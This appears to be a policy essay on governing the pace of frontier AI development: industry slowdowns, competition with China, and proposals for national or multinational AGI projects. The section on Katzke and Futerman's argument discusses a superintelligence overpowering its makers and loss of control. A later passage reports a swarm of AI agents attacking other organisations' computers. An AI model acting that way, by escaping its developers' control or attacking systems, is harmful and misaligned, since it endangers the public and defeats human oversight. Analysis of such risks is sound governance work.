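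Embedded evaluators could help, since people with access to a company's offices and computers are more likely to notice a secret training run. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company can ask evaluators to leave if it admitted them voluntarily.

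Competition for staff makes companies more secretive. If two laboratories work closely together, each sees which of the other's researchers are worth hiring, and a researcher who moves takes unpublished ideas with them. The companies cannot promise not to hire from one another. The Justice Department stopped Apple, Google and four other companies from making such promises in 2010, and four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

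Amodei has tried to use competition for researchers to spread good practice. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy. This may work for policies that researchers like, but it is less likely to work for a slowdown if the best researchers want to join whoever is building the strongest model.

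Investors also expect growth. Suppose a slowdown delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by one year. At a discount rate of 10%, the company would lose about 9% of its value, or roughly $160 billion at the price its shares reached on their first day of trading. Shareholders who cared only about money should accept the delay if it raised the company's chance of avoiding ruin by at least a tenth, for example from 80% to 88%. OpenAI has delayed its own public share sale until it can, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also want a return.

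### Chinese competitors

An American agreement would not bind Chinese laboratories, and the White House does not want the country to lose its lead. Amodei shares this concern, and it is one of his reasons for opposing a pause. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while companies slow down, and he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

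How much it would give up depends on the size of the lead and of the slowdown. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and Chinese ones keep advancing at the Americans' present speed. If the Americans slowed to half speed, they would lose their lead in a year. At 80% of full speed, the lead would last two and a half years, but they would gain only about six months of extra time for safety research. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, American companies would probably need either a larger lead or some cooperation from China.

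### Does slowing down protect the leaders' profits?

AI companies, like other companies, can usually make more money if they agree to compete less. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, so an agreement with its competitors to cut such spending by a fifth would have saved it about $1 billion. A slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead keep its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

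Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his account of his own company, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A better reply is that Amodei has since asked for a law with outside checks, which would take some decisions away from the companies. This partly answers Karpf's objection, but such a law is exactly what Sacks dislikes. A profit motive also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can be right about a risk and still gain from the remedy.

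Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mainly on whom it slows. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a company that is behind continues at full speed until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would have much the same effect. A rule that also imposed heavy costs on smaller companies would instead protect the leaders.

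Sacks made this objection in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, and he warned that this would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern about the threshold is reasonable, because it is only about 32 times the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 used roughly a third of the threshold and cost $5.6 million, so a run at the threshold would have cost about $17 million at the same prices, and such runs get cheaper every year. Lawmakers could fix this without abandoning the bill, for example by adding a revenue test. California's law on frontier AI reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in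 annual revenue.

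## Would a single government build it?

AI companies have not agreed on how fast to develop AI, but a government could end the race within its borders by taking over development. Several people have argued that the United States will have to do this. As of December 2026, the U.S. government had funded projects that use AI in science, asked companies for voluntary promises and discussed owning shares in them, but it had not announced a project to build AGI.

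### The case for a takeover

Levin and Maas predicted in 2020 that governments would change their behaviour suddenly. In their account, each government keeps asking whether any amount of money would bring AGI within a few years. While the answer is no, governments can easily cooperate on AI, because cheating would bring only small or distant gains. Once the answer is yes, a government may reason that its rival could also build AGI that quickly, and start its own project immediately. Levin and Maas thought this could happen even if no government wanted AGI for conquest, and even if it was still unclear whether research had reached that point.

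Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AI would frighten officials, perhaps by hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons, and they might also discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. Congress would then provide trillions of dollars, the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the companies, which would probably become much like defence contractors such as Boeing.

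Aschenbrenner cites March 2020 as evidence that Washington could move so fast. Congress responded to Covid within weeks by approving spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He still expects a clumsy start, as the atomic bomb programme had. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale programme began only in December 1941.

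Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the government to take over is security. He doubts that any private company could stop China from stealing a superintelligence, which would make the company's precautions pointless. He also thinks that a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the American army for centuries. A single project could also use part of its lead to work on safety, which competing companies could do only by agreement. He isn't confident that a government would do it well, but he thinks that start-ups would do it worse.

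In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, put the idea to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Its definition of AGI was very demanding, requiring a system to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

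| Source | What would start a state project | What the government would do | What it could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas | A belief that money could bring AGI within a few years | Spend 10 to 100 times as much as existing projects | Possibly geopolitical dominance |
| Aschenbrenner | Frightening AI and evidence of Chinese spying | Merge the laboratories under government direction | A military lead that could be decisive even if it were only a few months long |
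| The Commission | Fear that China is further ahead than it looks | Give companies long contracts and priority for supplies | The advantage of being first |

All of these arguments depend on the first builder gaining something that a later one cannot. Aschenbrenner defends this assumption at the greatest length, and expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. The Commission says much less about it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and that he would rather have AGI in the hands of American democracy than of the Chinese government. This is a reason to prefer that America wins, but doesn't explain why coming second by a few months would be a disaster. If a country could safely catch up within a year, its government could let companies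 take the financial risk.

### Why buy what investors already pay for?

Companies are already taking that risk. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion this year. A government project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project would cost about $130 billion a year, which would raise that total by only about a fifth even if it displaced no private investment. A government that mainly wants AGI to appear on its own territory can let the companies' shareholders pay for it, and they will also bear most of the direct losses if the boom collapses.

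The comparison with the atomic bomb may also be misleading. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, but no country needed a Manhattan Project to produce it. Private companies supplied most of it, and armies bought what they needed. Governments have likewise let open industries make steel, computers and jet engines, and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of the supply chain and are the only customers.

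AGI would resemble electricity if it needed a lot of extra work before an army could use it, such as adding secret data, connecting it to weapons and training people to use it. The government could then buy the same model as everyone else and guard only its own additions. But a thief can steal an entire model by copying its weights, which isn't possible with a power station. A model that could plan and carry out a cyberattack without much help would also be closer to a finished weapon. The electricity comparison is therefore a good argument against nationalising the industry, but a poor one against having the government protect the laboratories. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

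In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a large national programme modelled on Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as it came to distrust nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also argue that a race to complete giant construction projects would suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their programme would fund AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, national datasets, power stations and research into methods that companies neglect.

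This plan is more about getting the most out of AGI than about building it. Apollo succeeded partly because everyone knew what counted as success, and a programme with at least six aims would have no single test of success like landing on the Moon. Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet Union, so a civilian label might not reassure China much. Still, if companies are going to build AGI anyway, the government may get more from funding work that companies do not fund.

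### Could a sprint defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent and improve too quickly for other countries to keep up or intervene.

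Under these assumptions, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its power use, buildings and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for precautions. If Chinese spies could steal the research, the project would also help China keep up, but security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

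The same assumptions make an accident worse. An AI that could overpower China's army could also overpower its makers, and the rapid progress that would give it such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same military advantage over other Americans. That would make it much easier for them to stage a coup, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

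Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States would still build superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it prefers the 10% risk. Holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, or if the American project raised the risk of war by more than about 10 percentage points.

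They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that expects its rival to hold back with probability p should do the same if

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above one in nine. That result depends heavily on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

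An agreement would be much harder to check than they expect. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, but in 2026 companies can use the same data centres to train their best models and to answer customers' questions. This overlap also weakens the idea that a country avoids the trap by leaving AGI to companies. If China feared an American superintelligence, it would have almost as much reason to attack a private data centre as a public one.

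Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which makes the danger of war more concrete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that a national project that relied on today's supply chains could end up with Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years, and a government that believed it was in a race might not wait.

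### One Western project or several?

A government could avoid some of these problems by merging the Western laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether that would help.

| Issue | How one project could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | They would no longer be rivals | Teams inside the project might compete, and nobody would gain by exposing a rival's unsafe model |
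| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the lead and leave time to pause | China might merge its laboratories too, and leaders who had promised to beat it might refuse to pause |
| Theft | There would be fewer systems to guard, with more money to guard them | A bigger prize would attract earlier and more determined attacks |
| Concentration of power | Lawmakers could write checks and balances into the project | No competitor could match it, and it would be very close to the government |

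Forethought is unsure about the first three issues overall. It expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but thinks regulation could achieve some of the same benefit. It cannot tell whether a merger would slow or speed up the contest with China. Even the security gain is uncertain, because a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

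Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of the fourth issue. Competing companies have to sell their best models to stay in business, so many people get access to them. A single project could keep its best AI for itself. Lawmakers could require it to share, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power.

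Aschenbrenner and Forethought both fear a coup. He expects the constitution and the army's traditions to prevent one, while Forethought puts more trust in rival companies that are strong enough to notice and resist. Neither safeguard has been tested against an AGI. Constitutional limits work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, so they may weaken if AI does those people's jobs. Competition gives little protection if one company gets far ahead. Forethought suggests that the government could then limit the company's lead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model.

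Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of builders, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. A government can also get closely involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the projects. These arguments seem sound, but they show only that several projects could survive, not that a frightened government would allow it.

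### What has the United States done?

President Trump made the comparison with the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project. It describes a shared computing platform on which scientists would use federal data to train AI models for particular fields, run AI agents that test hypotheses, and control robotic laboratories. The order also required the department to list at least 20 problems to work on, in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

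The order does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy (2025) described the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, October 2026) used a grander phrase, "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but described a collection of 297 research projects. An AI that helps science, for example by designing better magnets, could be extremely valuable without being general enough to do a lawyer's job.

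The budget is also much smaller than the comparison suggests. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Mission across 278 projects in July 2026. That averages about $18 million per project, not much more than the estimated $12 million of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Alphabet spends $5 billion on data centres and equipment in about nine days. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports smaller awards since then, with $159 million for the October round of larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

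A commitment by agencies also differs from new money from Congress. A president cannot pay for a Manhattan Project by executive order, and Trump's order states seven times that the work depends on available appropriations. A year later, the Mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more funding, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says he also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not have to argue for their budget in public, because most of Congress did not know the project existed.

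Companies supply much of the AI for the Genesis Mission. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The government contributes scientific data, supercomputers and the staff of its national laboratories, and gets access to models it did not have to develop. The mission is therefore closer to Chessen and Martell's Apollo programme than to Aschenbrenner's Project, though far smaller than either.

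The rest of Aschenbrenner's political forecast has also done poorly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked it in May 2026 and found no merger of laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated alliance of democracies. Most of the technical forecasts Dubach examined were doing well. Since then, a swarm of OpenAI's agents has attacked other organisations' computers, which is close to the kind of shock Aschenbrenner expected to make the government intervene. Trump responded with a voluntary accord. Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project runs until 2028, so he could still be right.

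Levin and Maas made a conditional forecast, which is harder to test. They said governments would sprint to build AGI once they saw that money could bring it quickly. They were right that countries would feel pressure to race, and American officials now talk about superintelligence and a race with China. But the US government has not started a sprint of its own. The likeliest reason is that Levin and Maas assumed only a rich state could afford one, but so far companies have been able to pay. The government could therefore help the country race by speeding up permits, limiting regulation and restricting chip exports.

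### Is China's government building AGI?

Americans who argue for a state project usually assume that China has one or soon will. China's national plan of 2017 did aim to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 was mostly about use, with a target of 90% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. In November 2026 China also inaugurated a state-owned National Data Group, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* lists among its highlights. The government has worked hard to spread AI through the economy, which is a different task from building AGI first.

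Song-Chun Zhu, who left a professorship in Los Angeles to run the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed in 2023 that China give general AI the same priority as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. His proposal resembles the American Commission's and is similarly poor evidence of what the government has decided to do.

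Private companies pay for most of China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. A national fund for AI companies, set up a month earlier, had 60 billion yuan. The government's latest semiconductor fund is much larger. It raised 344 billion yuan in 2024 from the finance ministry, state banks and other investors. Putting more state money into semiconductors makes sense if the main obstacle is a shortage of chips, which American export controls make hard to buy.

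Private ownership gives a Chinese company less independence than it would give an American one. Government-backed funds have invested in AI start-ups for more than a decade, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these investments often carry decision-making rights. It also cites a study of firms that had taken both government and private venture capital, which found that 71% got the government's money first. This suggests that private investors often follow the state's lead, although the figure leaves out firms with only one kind of investor and so does not show what share of the industry the state funds.

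A secret government project is still possible, but one near the frontier would need so many scarce chips that private laboratories would notice the shortage. China may also be pursuing a different advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories use AI, and that the factories then produce data that no rival has. Limits on chips for training might not stop this. An American rush to build AGI would not directly counter it either, because the contest would be over how well each country uses AI.

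### Why governments have waited

A government that can take over later has a reason to wait. Suppose a state project costs $130 billion a year and being too late would cost the country $5 trillion. If the project would reliably prevent that loss, delaying it for a year is worthwhile unless there is more than a 2.6% chance that the delay would make it too late. Meanwhile, companies discover which methods work, and officials can buy from several companies. A government project would also struggle to hire researchers whom companies can offer millions of dollars.

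Owning shares in AI companies would be a cheaper way for a government to gain control than building a general AI itself. The American government already owns a stake in Intel, for which it paid $8.9 billion, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it influence major decisions. Trump has reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI companies, but nobody had published any details by July 2026. A Senate bill, S. 4825, would go further by making certain AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund, along with votes and board seats. At Anthropic's price on its first day of trading, half the company would be worth about $875 billion. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

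People with little else in common support public ownership. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always for similar reasons. That is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it can't settle whether AI is an exception.

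Smaller countries have fewer choices. In 2026 Britain set up a £500 million fund for its own AI companies. That is less than Meta's capital expenditure over two days. A fund of that size can help start-ups and make Britain a little less dependent on foreign AI, but it cannot pay for a frontier laboratory.

A financial crash could make the American government change course more quickly than any argument about superintelligence would. If investors stopped paying for data centres while officials still believed that China was close behind, the government would have to choose between funding the work and letting it slow down. Proof that China had stolen a leading model would strengthen the case for the government to take over the laboratories' security, and perhaps the laboratories themselves. Judging by the US-China Commission's priorities, Washington was far from a takeover in late 2025. A year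 after the Commission called for a Manhattan Project, its list of recommendations began with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

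## Would several governments build it together?

A government that finds AGI too expensive or too dangerous to build alone could share the work with others. Researchers have drawn up detailed plans for a joint project, but by early December 2026 no group of governments appeared to have started one. European countries have come closest by agreeing to set up a shared laboratory for advanced models. Its initial budget is tiny compared with those of the leading companies.

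### Why states might join

A medium-sized country would save a great deal of money by sharing the cost. The Netherlands would have to spend about 12% of its GDP to match Meta's budget of roughly $140 billion a year. In Forethought's plan for a joint project, the eight founding countries other than the United States would together supply 15% of the money. If the project cost as much as Meta spends, those eight would pay $21 billion a year, or about $2.6 billion each on average, which is roughly 0.2% of Dutch GDP. The United States would save less, since it would still pay 52%, or $73 billion.

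A joint project could also claim to act for more people. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) points out that Americans are only about 4.2% of the world's population. A purely American project would therefore leave the other 95.8% with no share in owning or running it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Countries outside the project would then have a strong interest in who controlled it.

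Rivals might fear a joint project less than a national one. A president could plan a surprise attack in secret, but would find it hard to recruit several allies and companies without anybody finding out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that partners would have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much computing it would use. They could share some of that information with a worried rival.

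Finally, partners that pooled their chips might get far enough ahead to slow down at a dangerous moment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for avoiding a race, warning that an American race with China could end with China winning, with a war, or with both countries losing control of a superintelligence. Both countries have an interest in preventing that loss of control.

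They also doubt that China is racing yet. Its public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in a race. But a project that included only America's allies could make China feel that it had to start racing. The triple risk is therefore a better argument for cooperating with China than for an alliance of democracies.

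### What puts governments off

A joint project may produce benefits that its members cannot keep to themselves. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, a particle physics laboratory that European governments founded. CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993, and many of the companies that grew rich from the web were in the United States, which is not a member. An AGI project could charge outsiders to use its models, but if it lowered the risk of catastrophe, outsiders would benefit without paying. A country that expects its neighbours to pay for a careful project anyway has little reason to contribute, unless members reserve something valuable, such as advanced chips, for contributors.

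Each new partner is also another place from which secrets can leak. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship who arrived with the British scientists. If each member of a project had an independent 5% chance a year of suffering a serious theft, a project with nine members would have a 37% chance a year of at least one. Still, several of the other atomic spies were American, as Belfield notes, so keeping foreigners out would not have kept the bomb secret.

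Partners also have to agree on who hosts the project. The members of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, were deadlocked for about eighteen months over whether to build it in France or Japan. France won in 2005, but Japan got about a fifth of the staff posts and the right to nominate the director-general, although it would pay only about a tenth of the cost. A fusion reactor brings its host jobs and prestige, but the host of an AGI project could send soldiers into the data centre and take the AGI, so the argument would probably be much worse.

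Europe pays for about 45% of ITER and the six other members about 9% each, mostly by making parts instead of sending money. Each member wanted its own industry to learn from the work, so factories in different countries make pieces of the same component, which then have to fit together. In 2008 the US Congress cut that year's contribution from a planned $160 million to about $11 million. The other members could not easily replace the US, which was responsible for essential parts.

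Decisions take longer when every partner has a say. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea of an international fusion project in 1985, but governments did not sign the ITER agreement until 2006. They hoped to start the reactor in 2016, and now plan to begin research with it in 2034. Technical faults caused some of the delay, but even eighteen months spent choosing a site would leave an AI project out of date before it ordered its first chips, because AI companies now replace their best models within months.

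The strongest partner may stop sharing once the project is close to success. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb. Britain built its own and tested it in 1952. An ally that remembers this will want guarantees before it contributes chips or researchers.

### CERN, ITER, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

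CERN's founders had a cost problem much like the one in AI. Progress in physics came to depend on larger particle accelerators, which became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Governments paid for one machine at a time, each larger than the last, so they could judge the results before committing more money. A joint AI project could build its data centres the same way. But CERN can publish its results because they have little military value. ITER can even include the United States, China and Russia, probably because none of them expects fusion to give a rival a sudden advantage.

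Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer match because its technology mattered to both business and the Cold War. The United States could have built the network alone. COMSAT, the company Congress created to build it, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other countries signed up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government shared control because it wanted to win over developing countries, and imposing a network on them would have undermined that aim. It also needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their territory.

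Under the interim agreement that members signed in 1964, each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system. This gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If a dispute over matters such as the budget or launches lasted more than 60 days, the additional votes required fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block a decision indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

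In return for these generous terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. By then the network had reached every continent. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition had driven down prices and the end of the Cold War had weakened America's main reason for supporting it.

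The Baruch Plan was a failed attempt to put a dangerous technology under one international body. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not surrender its veto. Neither side would make itself vulnerable first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

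| Precedent | Condition that mattered | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | One country could not easily afford the equipment | Yes for medium-sized states, no for the United States and China |
| CERN and ITER | Sharing results gave rivals little military advantage | No |
| Intelsat | The leader needed something from its partners | Partly, because the United States depends on foreign chipmakers |
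| Intelsat | Outsiders could not build a serious competitor quickly | No, because China has strong AI companies |
| Baruch Plan | Rivals had to accept inspections and give up a lead | They would have to again, and AI is harder to inspect |

AI also has a large private industry, which none of the four projects had to absorb. The US government created COMSAT partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly, and did so before AT&T had a global satellite network. An AGI project would have to win over or overrule companies that already spend more than $700 billion a year.

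### Four designs

The main proposals differ most in who makes the decisions and in what happens to everyone else's AI.

| Design | Who decides | Other frontier projects | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly the United States, with limits on major decisions | Members ban them unless the project approves | May join, but not as a founder |
| Allied partnership | The United States, after consulting allies | Gradually join the partnership | Excluded |
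| MAGIC | A new international body | Illegal | Could be a leading sponsor |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Allowed in one version, suppressed in another | May buy shares |

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 calculations.

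The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obey the rules would get 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other founders.

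The two-thirds vote may be a weaker limit than it looks, because companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States' 52% would be just over two-thirds of the 77% that carried votes. Unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%, the only remaining limit on the United States would be the need for other founders' agreement.

Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the 10%, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier models. This gives outsiders a strong reason to comply, but China might respond by speeding up its own AI development.

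The most serious objection is that the United States could take everything once the AGI worked. Besides the shutdown switches, MacAskill proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. He admits that this may not be technically possible. Even if it is, the founders would have to unlock the model before anyone could use it, and half of the computing would be on American soil.

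MacAskill argues that the United States might accept a joint project because it would give up little and get first claim on its partners' chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. He thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve explosively, although he doubts they will. But leaders who believed this might instead choose to build the AI alone, because sole control would look more valuable to them.

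Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the big AI companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies in that programme pay different amounts and get different levels of access to the technology. The AI partnership would start with one pilot data centre in the United States and expand if the pilot went well. Chipmakers would sell the partnership their newest chips first, and it could pass them on when the next generation arrived. Companies that wanted to work at the frontier would eventually have to join.

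Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Its main weakness is that allies would help to pay but probably would not get a vote. Belfield replies that allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain during the project and leave if it went badly. Their threat to leave would be strong while the United States still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but much weaker once the AGI existed.

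Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a stricter design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI. It would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would first try to make a provably safe version of existing models, and attempt something more capable only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries from narrower AI. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argues that a worldwide limit on computing would let MAGIC do this work without being drawn into a race.

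Everywhere else, governments would make cloud companies block any training run above a limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 calculations. They accept that better software will let people build dangerous models with less computing, but say governments could lower the limit over time. But the final training run of DeepSeek's inexpensive V3 model used more than three times the suggested limit, so even before lowering it, governments would have to police many more organisations than the few companies at the frontier.

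The larger objection is that the great powers would never agree to such a ban. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. MAGIC is therefore best read as describing what full control would require.

Bostrom proposes that countries share AGI by owning stock in the companies that build it. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Investors would supply the money, and the companies could rely on existing property law instead of waiting for a treaty. The company's home government would still regulate it and could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Poor people would own very little, but Bostrom calculates that ownership would be less unequal worldwide than if a national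 project gave equal shares to Americans alone.

Foreign shareholders would have reason to worry that the American government might seize the company, tax away its profits or keep the best AI for itself. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving other countries codes that would shut down the American data centres if enough of those countries agreed. He also expects rich and powerful Americans who own shares to oppose a seizure. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was a step towards his model, but the Senate bill on public ownership would move away from it.

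Even secure property rights might not satisfy China. A Chinese fund could profit from an American AGI while the Chinese army feared what the American army would do with it. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, but replies that they would have even more reason to do so if the American AGI belonged to the government or to a private company closed to foreign investors. This is a fair defence against those two alternatives, but not against a joint project that China would be willing to join.

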